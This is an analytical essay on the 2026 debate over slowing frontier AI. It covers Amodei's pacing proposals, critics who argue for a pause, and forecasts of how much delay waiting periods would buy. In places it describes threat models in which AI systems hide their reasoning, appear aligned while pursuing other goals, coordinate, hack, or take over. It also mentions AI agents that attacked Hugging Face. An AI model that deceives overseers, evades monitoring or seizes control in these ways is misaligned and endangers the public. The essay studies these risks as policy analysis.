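A proper explanation of how slowing AI down became a leading story would need weekly counts of news stories about it from June to October, along with search data and a regular poll asking people to name the country's main problems, as McCombs and Shaw did in Chapel Hill. Nobody appears to have published such a series for these months. The available numbers each measure a different thing at a single point in time. The 100 million for Coxon's posts is almost certainly a count of views on X, where one person can account for several, and it doesn't show how many people read past the first line. The 107 Democrats were responding to a request from colleagues in an election season. The only other evidence is the order of events, which can rule out some explanations but can't confirm any.

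The timing counts against the idea that company leaders set the agenda. The resignation, the Sanders announcement, the alarm in Congress and the letter to Johnson all preceded Amodei's essay. OpenAI had posted a policy text a few days before the essay, in which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported international rules on when development should "slow or stop", but that text is unlikely to be what alarmed Congress. Berkowitz suggests that the companies were trying to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, which would mean that they were reacting to the agenda (a later section covers their motives).

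They did change the question people asked, from whether to build AI to how fast to build it. On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that lawmakers, investors and millions of others now wanted to know why anyone was racing towards a technology that its own builders thought could destroy humanity. Four days later, in the same outlet, Berkowitz took it for granted that development would continue, asking whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and pointing out that China showed no sign of stopping.

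Another explanation is that the Hugging Face attack alone made slowing AI down a leading news story. It came early enough, and reports in late August brought it back into the news on a larger scale. However, seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the uproar in Congress, whereas a typical focusing event has its greatest effect within days. Interest might have been building throughout August, but only a weekly count could show that. More likely, the attack made people more receptive to later warnings. When Coxon warned about systems that could "hack anything", readers had recently heard of AI agents hacking a company.

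The third candidate is the campaigners and legislators who already wanted limits. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, was reporting on bills in the United States and Britain on the day Coxon resigned. Campaigners had also begun to address the public directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that, in 2025 and early 2026, the group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a popular creator and 1.8 million for an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored. The sponsored videos had sizeable audiences, but far smaller ones than Coxon's. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) judged the 2023 sentence on extinction the most successful attempt to win public and media attention, but found little strong evidence of a wider effect.

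Campaigners may have had more influence by a slower route. According to the Inquirer, wealthy donors had spent a decade funding nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and some of the people involved went to work in AI laboratories. If this funding helped create a workforce that would sign the July letter or agree with Coxon in public, then "campaigners" and "company insiders" are overlapping explanations.

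None of the three explains why this resignation drew so much attention. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and a researcher named Sharma resigned in February 2026, without comparable effects. Fortune credits the change in opinion about data centres. The attack, the elections and Hubinger's reply were also new, and a few resignations are not enough to separate the effects of these factors. The best reading of the evidence is that a junior employee triggered the surge of attention after the attack and several years of campaigning had made conditions favourable, and that company leaders then supplied the proposal at the centre of the debate.

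### "Slow down", "stop" or "regulate"

The employees had chosen the word "pacing" carefully. Mowshowitz praised them for avoiding "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and for separating preparation from action, so that people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. He predicted that opponents would ignore these distinctions. Sympathetic and neutral writers ignored them too. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, presented a request for tools as a request for a slowdown, although the article itself was accurate. The admiring Deseret News column summarised the letter as a demand to slow down "until humans ensure that these models can be controlled". That is much closer to the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition of 2025 than to anything the employees had written.

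Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, objected to the letter's wording from the other side. He said the phrase "To realize AI's potential" implies that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not open their joint statement by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz thought this criticism was too harsh but broadly agreed with it.

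After Amodei's essay, most headlines used the language of slowing. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) used the word itself, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) and Berkowitz both referred to brakes, which can slow a vehicle or stop it. Journalists had good grounds for this language, because Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" of improvement and, in a post quoted by TechRadar, described the essay as being about "why the AI industry should slow down". Johnson's "emergency moratorium" fits the pause that Sanders wanted far better than anything Amodei had proposed, and a moratorium is easier to reject than a slowdown. A hostile column in The Daily Wire summarized Coxon's aims by listing government regulation at home and abroad first, and slowing after that. These are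 only examples, as nobody seems to have counted how often each word appeared.

Each name invites a different objection. "Stop" makes people think of the cures and profits they would lose, "slow down" makes them ask about China, and "regulate" starts the familiar American argument about the size of government. Compliance is also easier for outsiders to check under some names than others. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". An inspector could check whether a company had stopped training new models, but nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have moved, so it could claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed. Anthropic had committed to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators, which does not in itself slow anything down. A headline about inspections would have described that part of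 the news more accurately.

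## Whether to build or how to build: Dario Amodei's two essays on pacing

Admitting outside evaluators was one part of the plan that Amodei published in September 2026. The plan rests on his view that people who ask whether AI is worth its risks overlook how much those risks depend on how companies build it. Amodei (2026) explained this view more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. That was less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

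### The proposals

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Some banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors who work alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

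In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September, Amodei wanted to speed up politics and also slow down AI.

In November he turned the step about democratic countries into an outline for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

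1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.
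5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit would probably be a waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's suggestion of 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

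Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei's case for building AI slowly, rather than stopping, goes roughly like this:

1. The risk from AI is not fixed. It depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.
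2. A sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so how they do it matters enormously.
3. The right choices can make the risks very small.
4. Stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable.
5. Developers should therefore carry on, but slowly enough to make the right choices.

He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

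Amodei gives reasons for his claim that the risk depends on people's choices. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is hard to dispute. For example, a better-sealed test environment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

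But few of the people who fear AI think the outcome is pure chance either. When a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the figure normally includes a guess about how carefully companies will behave. And a risk that depends on choices can still be a gamble, because choices can change the odds without making the outcome certain.

Amodei also claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but nothing he writes about safeguards establishes this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless development has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the greatest possible care would cut this to 10%. Care would then remove three quarters of the risk, and Amodei would be right that "how" matters enormously. But a 10% chance of catastrophe is not very small, and most people would refuse to board a plane that had a 10% chance of crashing. To show that care can make the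 risk very small, he needs evidence of how low the risk can go, and how soon.

He introduces the claim by saying that people can never reduce risks to zero, "as with anything in life". The comparison is more reassuring than it should be. People know that flying is safe because airlines have operated millions of flights and investigators have studied the crashes. Nobody has a record like that for AI more capable than its makers. Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

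In September Amodei had claimed more modestly that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce" the risk. The hypothetical fall from 40% to 10% would count as such a reduction. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to "very small" would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so.

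The remaining claim is about stopping. Amodei writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", which taken literally keeps both questions open. He also describes the "haunting" question of whether he, then a biologist, should work on AI at all. He answers the separate question of whether anyone should build very powerful AI in about a sentence at the start of each essay.

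In November Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and safe AI is possible. These are reasons to think that stopping is undesirable, not that it is infeasible.

The worry about authoritarian states counts against a halt that leaves China out, but not against one that includes it. In September Amodei set out three options: not building AI, which leaves it to authoritarian powers or denies people its benefits; building it too fast; and a careful middle way. As in Entman's example from before the Gulf War, none of the options is a negotiated one. Amodei does want talks with China about safety and pacing, but not about stopping together. If the two governments could verify an agreement to slow down, they could probably verify one to stop, which is easier to check.

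The benefits are a stronger argument. A pause would only delay them, but some people would die before they arrived. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. How much delay is acceptable depends on how much danger it removes, which is the point in dispute.

The third reason, that safe AI is possible, repeats the premise that most needs support. It is also a weak claim, because safe AI could be possible in principle and still be unlikely by the date when companies expect to need it.

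Amodei's judgement of what is feasible has changed quickly. In January he thought even a slowdown was basically impossible, and by September he was calling for one. Whether a halt is feasible depends partly on whether people like Amodei are willing to stop, so when he calls it infeasible he is partly describing his own position. Karpf (2026) insists in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and also questions letting a company that is winning the race set its rules.

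### If others will build anyway

The case for building AI is much stronger for a single company than for humanity as a whole. Dozens of companies and governments each make their own decision, although "whether to build AI" sounds like a single one. Anthropic can only decide for itself. If it abstains while the others continue, the risk does not fall to zero and may rise.

| What happens (all numbers invented) | Chance of catastrophe |
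|---|---|
| Every company and country stops | About 0% |
| One careful company stops and the others go on | 40% |
| The careful company builds too, and the others copy some of its practices | 30% |
| The same, but the extra competition makes everyone hurry | 45% |

If the careful company cannot bring about the first outcome, and joining the race leads to the third, then it should build, even though a 30% risk is appalling. A company that fears AI and builds it for this reason is not hypocritical. The argument works equally well when the outlook is bad, so it doesn't need the premise that anyone can make the risk very small. But a company that relied on this argument alone would have to tell the public something much grimmer than Amodei does.

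As the last row shows, the argument is vulnerable because a careful company can speed up the race more than it improves safety. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

In the autumn of 2026, this disagreement grew into a long argument among people who worry about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had attacked a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people at reckless AI companies to resign at once and tell the world why. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) agreed with Alexander. If the leading companies paused, he argued, the trailing ones would catch up and take more risks, whereas a company with a lead has time to monitor its models closely or delay a dangerous one. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone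 within the next three years, so he is weighing a smaller danger than most of his opponents.

Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies that care most about alignment, according to a ranking quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His disputed "plan C" is for when both fail. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the good companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to overtake them.

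Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this functionally the same as an open bid for dominance, because in both cases people decide they are the good guys and must therefore accelerate. His objection has some force because every company can apply the same reasoning to its rivals, and if five companies each think they are the careful one, all five will build.

Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to finish a safe AI before its rivals finish a dangerous one. He clearly rejects plan C for companies, but he applies much the same reasoning to countries when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

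A single company has options besides building and abstaining forever. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop its capabilities research, announce that it has done so, and resume if the others do not follow. Its researchers could work on alignment and products in the meantime. The company would give up some of its lead for a chance at the first row of the table. Irving concedes that such a promise is hard to keep, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding, which companies seldom do.

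Anthropic's delay shows that a company can hold back on its own for a while. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if needed, whereas the length of Irving's pause would depend on what other companies did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the builders, who he thinks need "a damn good reason" to keep making something that might kill everyone. "Others will do it anyway" could be such a reason, but a company that offers it would have to show that its rivals would continue and that its own participation reduces the total risk.

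### The race to the top

Amodei answers that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer. He calls the mechanism a race to the top, in which competition pushes other companies to match one company's safety practices. Rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and its risk reports help the public judge the industry.

His most concrete example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

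This account comes from an interested party, but outsiders have seen the mechanism work at least once. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators. Amodei adds that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique that calls the strategy "deeply flawed", accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

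Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story, though he suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. His larger complaint is that Anthropic runs two races at once. By competing to build the most capable model, it draws others into that race too. He also thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate". If so, a company can win the race to the top and still build something that nobody can control. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top works from second place, though Amodei adds in the same footnote that it works less powerfully from there.

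Competition should also push companies much more strongly towards inspections than towards pacing. Letting in evaluators barely reduces a company's lead and looks good to recruits. A company that slows down loses its lead, and a rival gains most if it keeps going while others slow down.

Amodei seems to agree, because he does not rely on the race to the top alone. Stanton quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. For example, if four companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth had a 30% chance, the combined risk would be about 33%, assuming the risks were independent. Almost all of it would come from the fifth company. This is a good argument for a law that binds every company. It also means that a careful company cannot make the overall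 risk very small through its own choices.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 2023

Anthropic used to give the possibility of failure much more room. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which it published two weeks before the date on the pause letter, described the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as lying anywhere from "very easy to impossible". It divided that range into three scenarios:

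- In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but people can prevent it with a substantial scientific and engineering effort.
- In pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it might instead support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

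Anthropic also wrote that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so people should always act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had "sufficient evidence" that they were not. Under that wording, a company that did not know whether it could make superintelligence safe had to behave as if it might not be able to. In November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was impossible. His promise shifts the burden of proof from optimists to pessimists, because it allows a company that is unsure to keep building until someone convinces it that safety is impossible.

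The newer promise is better in one respect, because it commits Anthropic itself to stopping. In 2023 the company promised to raise the alarm and perhaps to support a general halt, while Amodei now says "we would stop". But he does not say what evidence would persuade the company, who would assess it, or what would happen if Anthropic thought safety was possible but unlikely.

Scenarios between the extremes are the most problematic, because both documents allow Anthropic to keep building in them. *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should treat nearly all intermediate scenarios as nearly pessimistic ones. It says that a developer should stop and work on safety if it thinks its next model has even a 1% chance of causing extinction, and it sets the acceptable risk at one in a million. Nobody can currently estimate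 a risk that small for a new kind of AI, so in practice the rule would require companies to stop as soon as their models became powerful enough to be a threat. A looser threshold would be easier to apply, but Amodei hasn't given one.

The same post quotes a July 2025 interview in which Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, placed the world in the middle scenario. He argued against the pessimistic scenario on the grounds that alignment techniques seemed to be working, and against the optimistic one because researchers had seen laboratory models appear aligned while pursuing some other motive. His best estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was "somewhere between 0 and 10%". That range includes both a negligible risk and the 10% in the invented example.

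In an interview that month, Amodei also said that if models got a few years ahead while alignment techniques stayed the same, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". In September 2026 he did advocate slowing down, saying that capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. This is some evidence that he means what he says about risk.

In the same interview Amodei dismissed people who claim to know that nobody can make AI safe, calling their arguments "gobbledegook". Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the view that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He has a point, since people who are certain of disaster have little reason to work on preventing it. But this answers only his most extreme critics. The LessWrong post replies that Hinton and Bengio think AI developers could solve alignment in principle but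 may well fail in practice. Someone who holds that view can reasonably want to know the odds before agreeing to discuss methods.

OpenAI was more specific about the odds and the timing. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever admitted that nobody had a way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. They announced a new team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team would first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use it to help align more powerful systems.

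OpenAI said that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" and explained in a footnote that success would require the team to provide evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That standard resembles the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute demanded two years later, but OpenAI attached no consequence to failure. If the team lacked a very high level of confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped that the findings would help people to "plan appropriately". A company could therefore fail to meet this standard and still build superintelligence. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira responded that July by calling for a pause, an alternative that OpenAI had not mentioned.

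The team lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company disbanded it, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The closure shows how easily a company can drop a safety target that nobody else enforces, though it does not show that the problem is insoluble, and other people can go on working on it. Amodei's essays set no date for solving alignment, so Anthropic has no deadline to miss.

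### Is the achievability of safety only an assertion?

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts the central claim instead of arguing for it. He calls the underlying view the "operational excellence theory of alignment", which holds that competent work and moderate caution are enough to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He believes Amodei has to hold this view, because nothing else would justify joining the race in order to improve it.

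He grants that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their jobs badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social ones. He also agrees with much of Amodei's policy, including that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. His doubts are about far more capable systems, because success with current models may not carry over to them, as Anthropic itself warned in 2023.

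The essays provide material for a reasonable reply. Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. In 2023 researchers had no models capable of serious deception or cyberattacks to study, but now they have some. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. These are reasons to expect progress, but they don't establish what the research will find.

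Amodei could also point out that, although nobody can demonstrate the safety of a system that does not exist yet, nobody has shown that a very small risk is unachievable either. If both sides are relying on judgement, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and requiring certainty in advance would mean deciding against building without waiting for the research.

The best reply, I think many readers would agree, lies in the legislation.

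A government that could block a training run would not have to share Amodei's confidence. This power would reopen the question of "whether to build" for each new model, and the government would answer it instead of the developer. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

Amodei's wording would let officials block a model only if they found that it posed an unacceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would make developers wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, the company could go ahead under Amodei's rule but not under the institute's.

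No such law exists yet. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton asked two academics what would follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may be willing to cooperate.

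## The case for asking first whether safety can be achieved in time

Amodei's plan relies on safety research catching up once companies slow down. Many of his critics want to know whether it can catch up before somebody builds superintelligence, and they think companies should stop, or slow down far more than he proposes, until the answer is known. They worry that aligning superintelligence could take decades while building it takes only a few years, though few of them believe that safe superintelligence is impossible.

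### The argument that present methods will fail

The most pessimistic position comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that worked on alignment long before ChatGPT existed. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, explain the institute's view. The group includes Nate Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their argument has four steps:

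1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". As evidence for the first step, they cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

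The third step, which Soares explained in 2025 on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is the most disputed. Developers grow AI systems through training, and he thinks these systems may have "weird alien drives" that nobody intended. In his account, much smarter systems would then rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people would "die as a side effect", even if the systems were not hostile to them.

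This conclusion applies to present methods, so it might not hold for a better training method. Yudkowsky doubts that one will come soon. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, at an alignment conference. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving indicated with his hand that he strongly disagreed, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

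Yet Irving also wants to pause AI development, so the case for a pause doesn't depend on sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. Public debates often leave out the view that alignment is solvable but AI development should still stop. When the news site Zeteo published Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, it paired his essay with one by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of such warnings. The editor asked whether readers should worry or whether the warnings were overblown. A reader choosing between those two essays might never learn that some people hold this third view.

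### Acting before anyone knows the answer

Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He means this as a rough figure that reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open. He wants a pause now because he does not expect people to settle those disagreements until it is "too late to change course".

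Uncertainty alone doesn't justify 50%, since somebody equally unsure could have said 10%. But Irving also lists four skills AI systems would need to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises as hacking, persuasion, hiding their thoughts from people, and planning together with other agents. All four are close to what companies deliberately train AI to do, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already shown some ability at hacking and coordination. These facts make the capability part of his argument fairly strong, but they are weaker evidence about whether future systems would want to use those skills against people.

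Irving's case for pausing depends less on the 50% risk estimate than on when the evidence will arrive. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman systems. After that transition, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, so success with weaker models might be little evidence that the same methods will work later. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept this argument and still want a pause.

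Irving told Tom Reed in a 2026 interview that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He has been optimistic about solving alignment in principle since at least 2024, when TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving* reported that he thought the problem was solvable and that researchers were making slow progress on it.

A pause would help only if people learned something during it. If the disagreements were no closer to being resolved after five years, governments would face the same decision again. Irving proposes to address this by funding a much broader range of alignment research while development slows. That makes sense, but the value of the pause would then depend on the quality of the research.

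Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and wants superintelligence banned. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". "Another" implies that there has already been one, and OpenAI had used the phrase "warning shot" for the Hugging Face attack. Miotti in effect denies that campaigners must produce more evidence of danger before governments act.

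He has also questioned whether companies would respond properly to such evidence. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had become too dangerous. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest danger rating in its own framework. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary commitments, though it isn't evidence about how long alignment research will take.

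ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign, says that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" and that prohibiting superintelligence would prevent extinction. The page compares the size of the two risks, as the headlines of 2023 mistakenly did. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, it gives no condition for lifting the prohibition.

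### How much time the proposed delays would buy

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants companies to pause AI research before governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland writes that companies should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

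In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, expects superintelligence in 2027. By his forecast, the delay would have to last about 13 years.

Lifland used the project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would buy. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a stricter rule, under which companies could use at most 15% of their computing power for capabilities research.

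| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
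| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", very fast progress as AI improves itself | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two". A 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14-day version about a tenth. The cap on computing would provide a year, but Larsen and Dean think even that is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

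The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research five times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it six times as fast. During a 60-day wait, a company using the old model does the equivalent of 300 days of unaided research instead of 360. Once it switches to the new model, it makes up the missing 60 in 10 days. A single waiting period therefore delays the company by 10 days. If each new model brings a similar improvement, ten waiting periods delay it by about 100 days.

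Similarly, a company that postpones a training run for six weeks can keep improving its methods in the meantime. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any gains in alignment and security, which were the purpose of Anthropic's delay.

In making these estimates, Lifland assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which he calls generous. He also assumed that Anthropic would keep up the 14-day version throughout the period of rapid progress. Both sets of figures are medians, and the possible results for the longer period vary widely. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

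How much AI speeds up AI research matters even more. If the newest model adds little to what researchers can do, withholding it barely slows a company, but if it adds a great deal, the same wait causes a longer delay. The forecasters have revised their view of this speedup before. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) moved the forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because they had become less optimistic about early speedups. The difference between 126 days and, say, 200 is therefore not worth arguing over, but the wait would have to be several times as effective as estimated to give Amodei even one extra year.

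Amodei called 60 to 90 days a starting point and wanted a government agency to be able to extend it substantially. His plan also includes a principle about moderating the pace of the whole industry, which the table leaves out. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a waiting period if politics allows, because the cap slows research at once and the waiting period has more effect later.

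The other side of the comparison is much vaguer. Lifland's "many years of slowdown" and Amodei's year or two are both judgements, not results of the model. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long it will take to solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, so precise figures for the delay can make the argument look more settled than it is. Still, the figures do show that Amodei's waiting period is too short by his own standard.

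It is also uncertain how much time there is without a new law. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil said on Patel's podcast that it was around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, alignment researchers may get their extra decade without a pause, but a 20% chance of having only two or three years is still a reason to prepare.

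Putting more resources into safety might also replace some of the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving customers' computing power to safety early on cuts this to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

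That is encouraging for anyone who dislikes delay, but Gan assumes that computing power produces knowledge that makes AI safer. MIRI would dispute this for current methods. Even if Gan is right, a 14% chance of catastrophe is far higher than the "very small" risk that Amodei promised.

### What a ban would have to define

Perrigo reported that by September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain were seeking to ban superintelligent AI through bills. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting him in support of a ban, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026). But Wang's sentence is about unconstrained self-improvement,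 and someone could agree with it and still prefer a speed limit such as Amodei's to a ban.

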